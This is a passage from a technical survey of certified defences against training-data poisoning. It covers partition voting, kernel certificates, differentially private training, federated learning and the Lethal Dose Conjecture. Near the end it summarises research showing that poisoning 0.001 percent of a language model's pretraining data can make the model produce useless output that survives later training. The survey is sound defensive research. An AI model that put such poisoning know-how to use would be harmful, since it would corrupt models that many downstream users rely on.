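This is the same similarity-weighted vote that the linear classifier became under a very strong penalty. Its exact certificate comes from flipping the labels of the examples that contribute most to the winning side, largest first, until the sum of contributions changes sign. With contributions of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3, the sum is 12. Flipping the first label lowers it to 2 and flipping the second lowers it to −6, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip. Kernel regression works the same way with different weights, which also don't depend on the labels. With more than two classes, computing the fewest flips needed to reach a particular class is NP-hard, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues give upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide.

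For a network of finite width w, the output differs from the kernel classifier's by an amount on the order of (ln w)/√w, with high probability, so the certificate is only approximate for an ordinary network. A defender who wants a proven guarantee can use the kernel classifier itself. This is a fairly modest change on CIFAR-10, where the experiments feed SimCLR features into a network with one hidden layer and no non-linearity, which amounts to a linear classifier on those features. As in the semi-supervised version of DPA, the defender has to trust the images, because the features are learned from all of them.

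### Whether many partitions are still worth it

On CIFAR-10 with strongly regularised kernel regression, EnsembleCert certifies a median of 219 label flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. The paper's main result is this gain of up to 26.5 percent with a hundredth of the models. The difference is larger on MNIST, with 356 flips certified for 12 partitions and 82 for 1,200. With 1,000 partitions, each model trains on about 50 labels and a single flip often changes its vote, so knowledge of the model adds nothing to the plain certificate.

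These medians cover only correctly classified test inputs, which if anything makes them look better than the median certified radius that other papers report. They are still below the medians Levine and Feizi achieved with the plain certificate on the same kind of features, which were 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions and 485 on MNIST with 1,200. The comparison in EnsembleCert holds the base learner fixed, and this learner presumably does poorly on tiny partitions because a penalty suited to thousands of examples is too strong for 50. EnsembleCert thus shows that ten partitions can be better than a thousand for a given learner, but it has not produced a larger median than the best heavily partitioned ensemble.

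More partitions also increased the median when regularisation was weak but reduced it when regularisation was strong. For the support vector machine on CIFAR-10, the number of partitions made little difference until the two certificates converged. A plausible explanation is that voting stabilises unstable learners but helps stable ones little.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues then removed the partitions. A single support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept a useful certified accuracy up to about 1,000 label flips, or 2 percent of the labels. The plain method cannot certify more than 500 flips with an ensemble of 1,000 models. For the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression's certified accuracy was still almost 80 percent at the number of flips where the best ensemble's, with ten partitions, had fallen to zero.

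A rough calculation suggests why, using ten similar partitions in which the similarity-weighted vote changes sign after 40 flips. A classifier trained on all the data adds up the ten scores, so the attacker has to cancel all of them, which takes about 400 flips. An ensemble first turns each score into a single vote, discarding the margin by which each model was right. The attacker then needs to change only six of the ten votes, which takes about 240 flips.

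None of this yet helps against an attacker who inserts or alters images. The shortcut works because the attacker cannot change the similarities between inputs, whereas inserting an image adds new ones. For general poisoning of deep networks, using many partitions remains the practical way to get a large certified radius. Even for label flips, a single kernel regression on a large dataset takes a lot of computation because it needs the similarity of every pair of training examples, which is why the researchers tried it only on the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s. The support vector machine avoids this computation through its strong regularisation, which can lower clean accuracy.

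### Bounds computed through training

EnsembleCert can take its flip counts from any method that certifies a single model. For networks of finite width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the method from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin and colleagues, 2025). Like the stability bound of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, this method encloses all the weights that training could reach under the allowed poisoning. It updates a range for each weight after every gradient step. If all the weights within the final ranges give a test input the same label, the method certifies that prediction.

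This approach needs no infinitely wide network, but the ranges keep growing during training. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the ranges can become too wide to certify anything within a few iterations, especially with many classes, and evaluations had covered only small multilayer perceptrons. They are describing a competitor to their own method, but they also compared the two directly on CIFAR-10, where the kernel-based certificate had a much higher certified accuracy.

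Exact certificates are harder to scale. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, derived the kernel-based certificate that EnsembleCert builds on, for both single inputs and whole test sets. Their version allows weaker regularisation, so the weights αᵢ change with the labels, and a mixed-integer program must search over both together. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* uses no kernel and instead encodes the poisoned data, the gradient steps and the final prediction in the program. The result is exact for an actual finite network, but the method can handle only very small models.

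## Poisoning bounds from differential privacy

Partitioning and bagging limit an example's influence by training most of the models without it. Differentially private training adds noise instead, so each model can use all the data. It was designed to protect the privacy of people in a dataset by making it hard to tell from a trained model whether the training data contained a particular record. The same property limits poisoning, because a record that hardly changes the model cannot do much damage.

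Let M be a learner that uses randomness, so that M(D) is a random model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of models and all datasets D and D′ that differ by one record. With δ = 0, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8. A positive δ allows a small additional difference. One possible choice of S is the set of all models that label a picture x as a cat, so the inequality also limits how far one record can shift the probability of a prediction.

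As with uniform stability, some authors let D and D′ differ by one inserted or deleted record, others by one replaced record. Unless stated otherwise, the radii below count insertions and deletions, so a replacement counts as two.

### Group privacy

An attacker usually changes more than one record. A chain of datasets extends the guarantee to r changes, as it did for uniform stability.

1. Let D₀ = D, D₁, …, D_r = D′ be datasets in which each differs from the next by one record, and let Pᵢ be the probability of the outcome after training on Dᵢ.
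2. The definition gives P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ for the first link and P₁ ≤ e^ε P₂ + δ for the second. Together they give P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.
3. After r links, P₀ ≤ e^(rε) P_r + δ(e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Making r changes to the training data multiplies ε by r, and δ grows even faster. At ε = 0.1, 16 changes can multiply a probability by 5, and δ becomes 38 times as large. At ε = 1, ten changes can multiply a probability by 22,000. The possible change in a probability grows exponentially with r, whereas under uniform stability the possible change in the score grew in proportion to r.

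### What an attacker can gain

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses group privacy to bound an attacker's expected success. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the defender will draw. He can make up to r changes, each inserting, deleting or altering one record. A cost function measures how far the trained model is from what he wants, for example its squared distance from a target model. He tries to minimise J, the average cost over the training noise.

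If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, then

J(D′) ≥ e^(−rε) J(D).

In the proof, the average cost is the integral, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost exceeds a. Privacy limits how far each probability can fall, and therefore how far the average cost can fall. To reduce the cost by a factor τ, the attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε changes. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 changes at ε = 0.1, but the guaranteed minimum is only three at ε = 1. If δ = 0, no number of changes can bring a positive cost down to zero, but if δ is positive, the bound no longer rules this out after enough changes.

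Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to test how much protection they give in practice. They targeted logistic and ridge regression, with noise added either to the training objective or to the finished weights. The attack first picks the records that seem most useful to alter, then adjusts them by gradient descent, using the derivative of the trained model with respect to each record. It keeps every record within the length that the private learner allows.

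In one experiment, the training data were the measurements of 310 orthopaedic patients, and ε was 0.1. The attacker wanted the model to classify ten patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. By altering up to 100 records, the attacker brought the average loss on the desired labels below 0.69, the loss of a classifier that gives both labels equal probability. In another experiment, with ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records (6.3 percent) considerably raised the predicted quality of a badly rated wine.

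These successes are consistent with the bound. At ε = 0.1, it guarantees that at least 37 percent of the original cost remains after ten changes, but the guaranteed share falls below 0.01 percent after 100. The attacks did less damage than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound is loose because it doesn't account for how the particular learner works.

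### A certificate for one prediction

The definition also gives a certificate if the defender predicts the label that a fresh training run is most likely to give x. This is randomized smoothing again, with the training noise as the source of randomness.

Suppose there are two classes, δ = 0, and the winning label has probability 0.9. The other label has probability 0.1, and r changes can raise this to at most 0.1 · e^(rε). The prediction cannot change while this is below one half, so

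r < ln(5)/ε ≈ 1.61/ε.

| ε | Upper limit on r | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The same radii apply with more than two classes, since all the other labels together have probability 0.1. The radii come from an upper bound on the other labels' combined probability. Applying the inequality to the winning label instead would guarantee only that its probability stays above 0.9 · e^(−rε), which at ε = 0.1 would certify five changes instead of 16.

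The radius grows slowly as the models agree more. At ε = 0.1, the losing probability must be below about 2 percent to certify 32 changes and below about 0.002 percent to certify 100. At ε = 8, it must be below 0.017 percent to certify even a single change.

A very small δ has little effect when the certified radius is small. With ε = 0.1 and a winning probability of 0.9, the radius is still 16 if δ is 0.00001, and falls to 15 if δ is 0.001. But δ also limits how large the radius can get. With the same ε and δ = 0.00001, this argument cannot certify more than 85 changes, even if every training run gives the same label.

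### Why training many models does not weaken the bound

To estimate the winning probability, the defender has to train many private models on the same data, which seems like it should use up the privacy guarantee. If a hospital published 1,000 models trained on the same patients' data, each with ε = 0.1, an observer could average out much of the noise. Summing the ε values would give a joint ε of 100, which is too large to provide meaningful privacy.

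The certificate, however, depends only on the privacy of a single training run, not on the joint privacy of all 1,000 models. Let p(D) be the probability that one training run on D gives x the winning label. This probability is fixed for each dataset, and the privacy of one run limits the difference between p(D) and p(D′). Training more models doesn't change p(D) or p(D′) and only gives the defender a better estimate of p(D).

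As in bagging, estimation error reduces the radius, and the attacker must not be able to predict the random draws. Suppose the defender uses 1,000 models to classify 10,000 test inputs into ten classes, allowing a total error probability of 0.001. A unanimous vote then proves only that the losing probability is below about 0.018, which certifies 33 changes at ε = 0.1.

A defender who trains a single private model gets a weaker guarantee. In the example with ε = 0.1, that model predicts the less likely label 10 percent of the time without an attack and at most 27 percent of the time after ten changes to the training data. Because each prediction depends on chance, none is certified.

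### Private training of neural networks

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. DP-SGD is a variant that makes each step differentially private.

1. Each training example enters the batch independently with probability γ.
2. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
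3. It adds up the gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. It updates the weights with this noisy sum.

Clipping serves the same purpose as the length limit on inputs to the linear classifier. Inserting or deleting an example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise partly hides this change. Random batches also help because each example is absent from most steps.

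In DP-SGD, no example may affect another's gradient. Batch normalisation violates this rule because it rescales each example using averages over the whole batch. DP-SGD therefore requires a different kind of normalisation, or fixed averages from an earlier training run on trusted data.

An accounting method adds up the privacy lost over all the training steps. A loose method overestimates ε, which shrinks the certified radius. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) analyzed r poisoned examples as a group instead of as a chain of r single changes. The chance that a batch contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − γ)^r, which is small if γ is small. They used Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, because its bounds can be added up over training steps. They reported guarantees "more than twice as large" as those of earlier certificates.

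*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out a mistake in the group analysis behind that result, which therefore needs recalculating. The theorem that Liu and colleagues relied on assumes that the whole group moves the gradient sum by at most C, but clipping guarantees this only for a single example. If all r poisoned examples land in one batch, they can move the sum by rC.

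The paper's corrected formula is valid but pessimistic, because it treats every batch containing any poisoned examples as if it contained all of them. With 26 poisoned examples and γ = 0.00256, only about 3 percent of those batches contain more than one.

### Using the whole privacy profile

One training procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, since a larger δ permits a smaller ε. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. In terms of the probability densities of the trained model,

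δ(ε) = max over D, D′ of ∫ max(0, p_D(θ) − e^ε p_D′(θ)) dθ,

where D and D′ range over all pairs that the attack in question could connect, and θ over all possible models. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. Here ε may also be negative.

The certificate is based on the most useful ε for each prediction. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the winning class's probability and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's.

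1. Rearranging the definition, the winner's probability after the attack is at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)). This holds for every ε, so the defender can take the largest value.
2. In the same way, the probability of any label other than the runner-up is at least e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)), again with the best ε.
3. The winner stays ahead if these two lower bounds add up to more than 1:

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

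For a total of r insertions and deletions, the defender computes a separate profile for each of the r + 1 possible splits between the two, and the condition must hold for every split. Taking the worst δ(ε) over all splits before checking the condition would also be valid, but it could give a smaller radius because different splits may be worst at different values of ε.

For DP-SGD, the profile for each split comes from two one-dimensional distributions. The number of deleted examples that would have entered a given batch follows a binomial distribution, and so does the number of inserted examples that enter it. Each example shifts the gradient sum by at most C, and in the worst case all the shifts lie along the same line. The method therefore compares two mixtures of normal distributions with binomial weights, instead of assuming that all the poisoned examples enter a batch together. A numerical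 procedure then combines the training steps by adding up the log ratio of the two densities. The resulting bound is, apart from numerical error, the best possible without further knowledge of how the network learns.

The condition also covers DPA if we treat DPA as a learner that picks one of its k partitions at random and trains on it. Then r insertions or deletions change at most r partitions, so δ(ε) = r/k for every ε ≥ 0. With ε = 0 in both terms, the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > 2r/k, the usual requirement that the vote gap exceed 2r. The paper counts an altered example as one change here, but it must count as two with Levine and Feizi's hashing.

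### The comparison on digits and photographs

The researchers tested the profile method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from a ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, and kept its normalisation averages fixed. They trained with σ = 3, a batch size of 128 and 50 randomly distorted copies of each image. DPA started from the same pretrained network, so both methods assume that ImageNet is not poisoned.

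The comparison uses eight passes through the data, with DPA at 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and at 100, 150 and 200 on MNIST. The results are shown as certified-accuracy curves, without a table of values. The researchers report higher certified accuracy than the earlier Rényi accounting gives for DP-SGD, but do not claim an improvement over DPA. More passes through the data reduce the certified radius, because the poisoned examples can influence the weights again at each additional step.

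A rough calculation shows how large the radii can be. The paper notes that at these settings a step with random batches behaves almost like one that uses all the data with noise of σ/γ. Over T steps, the effect of r poisoned examples grows in proportion to T, while the random noise grows only with √T. The poisoned examples can therefore shift the outcome by about rγ√T/σ standard deviations. For two classes, this gives

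r ≈ z(p) · σ/(γ√T),

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps, and γ is 128/50,000 = 0.00256. A winning probability of 0.9, for which z is 1.28, then certifies about 26 insertions or deletions, or 13 alterations.

This example also shows why a single pair of ε and δ is a poor summary. At δ = 0.00001, the same training has an ε of about 0.15, and group privacy certifies only ten changes. At δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.024, and group privacy certifies more than 20. A δ of 0.01 would be unacceptable as a privacy guarantee for patients, but it works well in a certificate, where the losing label only has to stay below one half. Most of the improvement over the usual pair comes from choosing δ to suit the certificate.

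To certify a radius of 26, DPA needs a vote of about 76 to 24 with 100 partitions, or 126 to 74 with 200. Private training at these settings would therefore have the larger radius only if splitting the data weakened DPA's vote below those levels. If all the models agree, DPA with 100 partitions certifies 49 or 50 changes, while a unanimous vote of 1,000 private models certifies about 42 with the same error allowance as before.

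Training those 1,000 private models would also take far more computation than training the 100 DPA models. Each private model passes through all 50,000 images eight times, for a total of 400 million image passes, not counting the 50 distorted copies. The DPA models together need at most 20 million, because each passes through only its own partition, up to 400 times. The private models can be trained in parallel before any test input arrives, but that doesn't reduce the total computation.

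### Poisoned users in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some users, who train it on their own data and return their updates. The server then averages these updates. A malicious user can invent all of his examples or send back an arbitrary update, so a limit on the number of poisoned examples is of little use. Partitioning doesn't isolate him either, because his update changes the model that the other users continue to train.

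Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, solve this problem by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ by all the data of one user. The server clips each user's update and adds noise to the sum, as DP-SGD does with gradients. Group privacy then gives a certified radius in malicious users, whatever each of them sends. With p₁ and p₂ as the model's average confidence in the top two classes, the prediction cannot change if

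r < (1/(2ε)) · ln[ (p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

For p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1, δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the formula certifies ten malicious users, compared with 16 from the two-class calculation, because it bounds the two confidences separately without using the fact that they sum to 1. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy server to do the clipping and add the noise correctly.

In experiments on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy increased the number of malicious users they could certify against, while very strong privacy reduced it. The extra noise made the models less accurate and brought the confidences of the top two classes closer together. Large differences between the users' data had a similar effect. They also extended Ma and colleagues' bound on the attacker's expected cost to federated learning, and found that this bound always improved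 with stronger privacy.

Xie and colleagues also certify against poisoned examples instead of poisoned users. For this certificate, each user trains with DP-SGD on their own device. Since each example belongs to only one user, the ε for the whole system is the largest ε of any single user, not the sum.

### When private training is the better choice

Private training does not split the dataset, but a very small dataset still weakens its guarantee, because fewer examples mean a larger γ for the same batch size. With 1,000 examples instead of 50,000, and the same noise, batch size and number of steps, the radius falls from about 26 to zero. Private training can do better than DPA in the intermediate case, where a model needs a large share of the data to learn the task but still learns it under noise. Pretrained networks make this more likely, though they also help the small models in DPA.

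Private training has a clearer advantage where DPA's separation fails, as in federated learning, or where privacy is already required to protect the people in the data. Privacy guarantees are also easy to combine with other random steps, so the profile method can cover attacks on both the training data and the test input.

Clipping and noise reduce accuracy. Doubling σ doubles the radius if the winning probability stays at 0.9, but the radius does not grow at all if the extra noise lowers that probability to 0.74. Training for a quarter as many steps also doubles the radius if the winning probability stays the same, but that probability may fall if the network has not finished learning.

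## How much poisoned data any learner can tolerate

Partition votes, bagging and private training all become less accurate as the defender seeks a larger certified radius. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi suggest that every learner can tolerate only a limited amount of poisoned data, with or without a certificate. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n₀ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of n examples can tolerate at most on the order of n/n₀ poisoned ones.

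Intuitively, if n/n₀ of the n training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n₀ examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner therefore can't count on a clean sample of that size, and a smaller sample contains too little information for the task.

### The statement

The conjecture concerns one test input x₀ at a time. Let y₀ be its most likely label and L the number of classes.

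1. n₀ is the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts y₀ with at least a fixed probability, say 0.9.
2. For every plausible learner and every n, an attacker can bring the probability of y₀ down to 1/L, the level of blind guessing, with an average of at most C·n/n₀ insertions and deletions, where C is a constant.

The word "plausible" excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers y₀. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. Because n₀ depends on the input, easy inputs should tolerate more poison than hard ones. For example, a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, which resembles a 6 or a 9.

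### A case with a proof

Suppose there are L equally common classes, and a learner can already tell whether two inputs belong to the same class, as if it had a perfect feature extractor. It only has to learn which label goes with which class. A learner is plausible here if swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps their probabilities in the prediction.

The first half of the proof shows how many clean examples the learner needs.

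1. Pick any wrong label y₁. A random example carries neither y₀ nor y₁ with probability 1 − 2/L, so n₀ examples all miss both labels with probability (1 − 2/L)^n₀.
2. In that event, swapping y₀ and y₁ changes nothing in the training data. The learner must therefore give both labels the same probability, which is at most 1/2.
3. The probability of a correct prediction is thus at most 1 − ½(1 − 2/L)^n₀.

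With ten classes (L = 10), a learner needs at least eight examples to reach an accuracy of 0.9. A learner that only memorises its examples needs 22, so n₀ lies between 8 and 22. Both bounds grow in proportion to L.

The second half gives the attack.

1. Train the learner on n clean examples. If it predicts y₀ with probability above 1/L, some other label y₁ has a probability of at most 1/L.
2. The attacker swaps the labels y₀ and y₁ throughout the training set.
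3. The learner now predicts y₀ exactly as often as it used to predict y₁, which is at most 1/L.

The two classes contain 2n/L examples on average. Each relabelling counts as two changes in symmetric difference, so the attack size is 4n/L. Since n₀ is proportional to L, the attack size is proportional to n/n₀, as the conjecture requires.

The paper also proves a result for the opposite extreme, where M inputs have unrelated labels and a learner can only memorise them. The learner needs on the order of M examples to have a good chance of seeing x₀. The attacker can delete every copy of x₀, which takes n/M deletions on average.

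### What remains unproven

For other tasks, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* gives a more general argument. Suppose two possible data distributions require different predictions at x₀, and let v be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/v examples. An attacker can make n examples from one look like n examples from the other by replacing vn of them on average. For a fixed n, the average number of replacements is therefore inversely proportional to this minimum number of examples, which is consistent with the conjecture.

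However, 1/v is only a lower bound on n₀, which can be much larger. Suppose an input has two possible labels and the correct one appears in 51 percent of its examples. Finding the correct label with probability 0.9 takes a majority vote over about 4,100 examples, so with a million examples, n/n₀ is about 240. But the correct label leads by about 20,000, so the attacker has to relabel about 10,000 examples to produce a tie. Attacking only half the time would also reduce the accuracy to one half, with an average of 5,000 examples relabeled. The ratio between the number of examples the attacker must relabel and n/n₀ grows without limit as the labels get noisier. No single constant C can therefore cover every task, and letting C vary by task would make the conjecture vacuous.

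The paper's third worked case, classes with normally distributed inputs, relies on the same lower bound and so has the same gap. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the first two cases as rigorously proven. It also notes that the conjecture, like pointwise certified accuracy, may overestimate the power of an attacker who wants to cause errors on many inputs.

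### Why partition voting reaches this order

DPA with k = n/n₀ partitions gives each base classifier n₀ examples. If each one votes for the correct label with probability 0.9, the winner leads by about 0.8k votes or more, and the certified radius is about half of that:

r ≈ 0.4 · n/n₀.

A unanimous vote would give the maximum, k/2 = 0.5 · n/n₀. Where the conjecture holds, DPA with the most data-efficient base learner is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

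CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, so n₀ = 1,000 gives 50 partitions and a ceiling of 25. The median radius in Levine and Feizi's experiment was 9, which corresponds to a lead of 18 to 20 votes out of 50. The median is below 25 because 1,000 images are not really enough for their network, which is right only 56 percent of the time after training on that many. The conjecture's n₀ refers to the best possible learner, which nobody knows, and its constant is unspecified, so it doesn't make 25 an upper limit for CIFAR-10.

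Partitions of size n₀ are the wrong choice in the example with noisy labels. With a million partitions of one example each, the vote is a majority count of the labels, and it withstands about 10,000 label flips. Each vote is barely better than a guess, but there are so many that the majority's lead is larger than it would be with a few reliable votes.

### Attacks on one test point in learning theory

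Learning theorists have studied a similar question for classes of rules, such as all linear classifiers. The attacker sees the training set and the test input, replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples, and succeeds if the learner misclassifies that input. Each replacement counts as one change. The learner's error is the probability that the attacker succeeds on a random training set and test input.

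Gao and colleagues consider the realizable case, in which some rule in the hypothesis class labels every input correctly. They prove that any class learnable without an attacker remains learnable, with certificates, if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the number of training examples, n. For example, if the attacker can replace √n examples, the defender can split the data into n^(3/4) partitions of n^(1/4) examples each. As n grows, the share of partitions the attacker can reach shrinks to zero, while each partition still becomes large enough to learn from. If the budget is instead a fixed share of the data, the error need not go to zero however much data the defender collects.

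Hanneke and colleagues determine how large the error is for a fixed share η. The answer depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable error is proportional to ηd. Their learner also votes over partitions:

1. Split the training set into about 7ηn partitions of at least 1/(7η) examples each. A suitable base learner then has an error of at most 7ηd without an attack.
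2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the base classifiers are wrong at the test input is at most 6 · 7ηd = 42ηd.
3. The attacker's ηn replacements reach at most another sixth of the partitions. Unless the event in step 2 occurs, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong, and the majority is right.

The lower bound uses a distribution with d − 1 rare inputs, each of which has probability η/2 and therefore appears about ηn/2 times. If the test input is one of them, the attacker can usually relabel every copy, and the other examples carry no information about its label. Any learner therefore has an error of at least ηd/32, as long as that value is below 1 percent. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,300. With five replacements among 50,000 examples and d = 10, the best achievable error is between 0.003 and 4.2 percent, so the bounds describe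 how the error grows but are of little use for predicting a radius.

The result fits the conjecture. Learning a class of VC dimension d to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of d examples, so n₀ is proportional to d in the worst case. The error ηd stays small as long as ηn is well below n/d, which is on the order of n/n₀. However, Hanneke and colleagues average over test inputs and allow the hardest realizable distribution, whereas the conjecture concerns each input under the given distribution.

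That difference matters when the distribution is benign. For linear classifiers through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Gao and colleagues show that learning remains possible as long as the budget is small compared with n/√d. Learning such a classifier takes on the order of d examples, so the tolerance exceeds n/n₀ by a factor of about √d, this time without label noise.

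In the realizable case, a defender can also guarantee a correct label, as Balcan and colleagues require, by considering every rule in the class that disagrees with at most ηn of the observed training labels. If the attacker corrupted at most ηn examples, the true rule is among them, so any label they all give the test input is correct. If two of them disagree on that input, either could be the true rule, and no method can guarantee the answer. The conjecture has no such condition because it concerns the probability of a correct prediction, not what the defender can verify from the observed data.

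Label noise makes the problem harder in this setting, because the attacker also sees which label the test input happened to get. For example, if a deterministic learner predicts a coin toss from earlier tosses, there is some bias of the coin at which changing a few of those tosses switches its prediction. The attacker can then always make the prediction wrong. Hanneke and colleagues use this idea to show that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to an error of about twice that of the best rule in the class.

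Randomness helps a learner tolerate poisoning. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* uses a standard technique from differential privacy, in which the learner picks a rule at random and each rule's probability falls exponentially with its number of training errors. The learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most about √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do much better. With d = 10 and η = 0.0001, √(dη) is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for dη. A different version of the learner has the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance.

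### Better learners give larger radii

If a base learner needs only half as many examples for the same accuracy, the defender can use twice as many partitions with equally reliable votes, and the certified radius doubles. This follows from the vote count alone and does not depend on the conjecture.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tests this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for distorting training images so that a network learns more from each one. Base classifiers trained this way matched the old ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on the traffic signs. The researchers then increased the number of partitions until base accuracy fell to its old level. At similar certified accuracy, the tolerated attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

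The distortions may not account for all of the improvement, because the new networks also trained with smaller batches and for three to five times as many passes through the data. The rules were also learned from data, and one of the two sets used on CIFAR-10 was designed for CIFAR-10, so the poisonable data may have influenced it. The other set was designed for ImageNet and worked about as well.

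A nearest-neighbour defence by Jia and colleagues tolerated far more poison than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compares images by a fixed description of their edges instead of by learned features. DPA reached a similar level of robustness when its base classifiers used the same edge description and could abstain if no training image was close enough, so the advantage had come from the base learner.

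### Partitioning ImageNet

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Using images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, they compared a single wide ResNet-50 with ensembles of 3 to 16 networks, making each network narrower as the number of partitions grew. Each network trained for 20 passes through its data. In the table, every network votes for its ten best guesses, and top-10 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class is among the ten with the most votes. Prediction time is for all 50,000 test images on one graphics processor.

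| k | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Top-100 accuracy | Total training time | Prediction time | Ceiling on the top-1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.7% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 15 s | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 69.8% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 29 s | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 66.8% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 32 s | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 59.6% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 47 s | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 55.7% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 59 s | 4 |
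| 16 | 18.3% | 48.4% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 119 s | 8 |

Training an ensemble took less time than training the single network, although prediction took up to eight times as long. The main drawback is that even three partitions reduce top-1 accuracy by 17 percentage points, in exchange for a certified radius of at most one image.

Wang and Feizi did not report certified accuracies, but the table implies upper limits. With 16 partitions, the certified radius cannot exceed eight insertions or deletions, or 0.0006 percent of the training set. Certified accuracy at any radius cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 18.3 percent.

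ImageNet has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 but supports fewer useful partitions because it also has 100 times as many classes. Splitting ImageNet into 16 partitions gives each about 80 images per class, compared with 100 for CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions. The proof for perfect features is consistent with this, since n₀ grows with the number of classes and n/n₀ is at most on the order of the number of examples per class.

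To choose k, Wang and Feizi recommend estimating n/n₀ by training a single model on a small part of the data, which takes minutes instead of hours. A seventh of ImageNet is enough for a top-100 accuracy of 80 percent, so the defender can use about seven partitions. A third of the data is far too little for a top-1 accuracy of 50 percent, since a single model trained on that much reaches only 33 percent. Voting raises top-1 accuracy only 3 to 8 points above that of the individual networks, so the defender cannot rely on it to make up for weak networks as it did on handwritten digits.

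### Pretrained features and the data behind them

The easiest way to make a base learner more data-efficient is to start from pretrained features. With perfect features, a learner needs only 8 to 22 examples to distinguish ten classes. One objection is that this only moves the trust to the pretraining data. The small n₀ doesn't count the images used to learn the features, perhaps a million of them. The certificate doesn't cover those images either, although poisoned features could change every vote, as in SS-DPA.

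Evidence from language models suggests the concern is practical. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), poisoning 0.001 percent of the pretraining data was enough for an attack that makes a model produce useless output, and the effect survived later training. The paper describes 0.1 percent as a realistic share for an attacker to poison, noting that Wikipedia alone supplies 4.3 percent of the pretraining data for the open model OLMo. These results make it hard to assume that a large web collection is clean, though they do not show that the image features used with DPA or bagging are equally vulnerable.

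Moving trust from the task's data to a pretrained network can still be worthwhile. A network published before an attacker took an interest in the task is safer than data collected for the task afterwards, so the certificate covers the more exposed part of the data. However, an attacker who poisons pretraining data may be targeting many future users, and the certificate is much weaker evidence when the pretraining images and the task's own images come from the same open web.

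A certificate that also covers pretraining would need a separate feature network for each partition, trained on its own share of the pretraining data. Splitting ImageNet into 16 partitions would limit the radius to at most eight images. The poisoned fraction that worked against language models, 0.001 percent, would be 13 images on ImageNet.

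## Certificates for the output of language models

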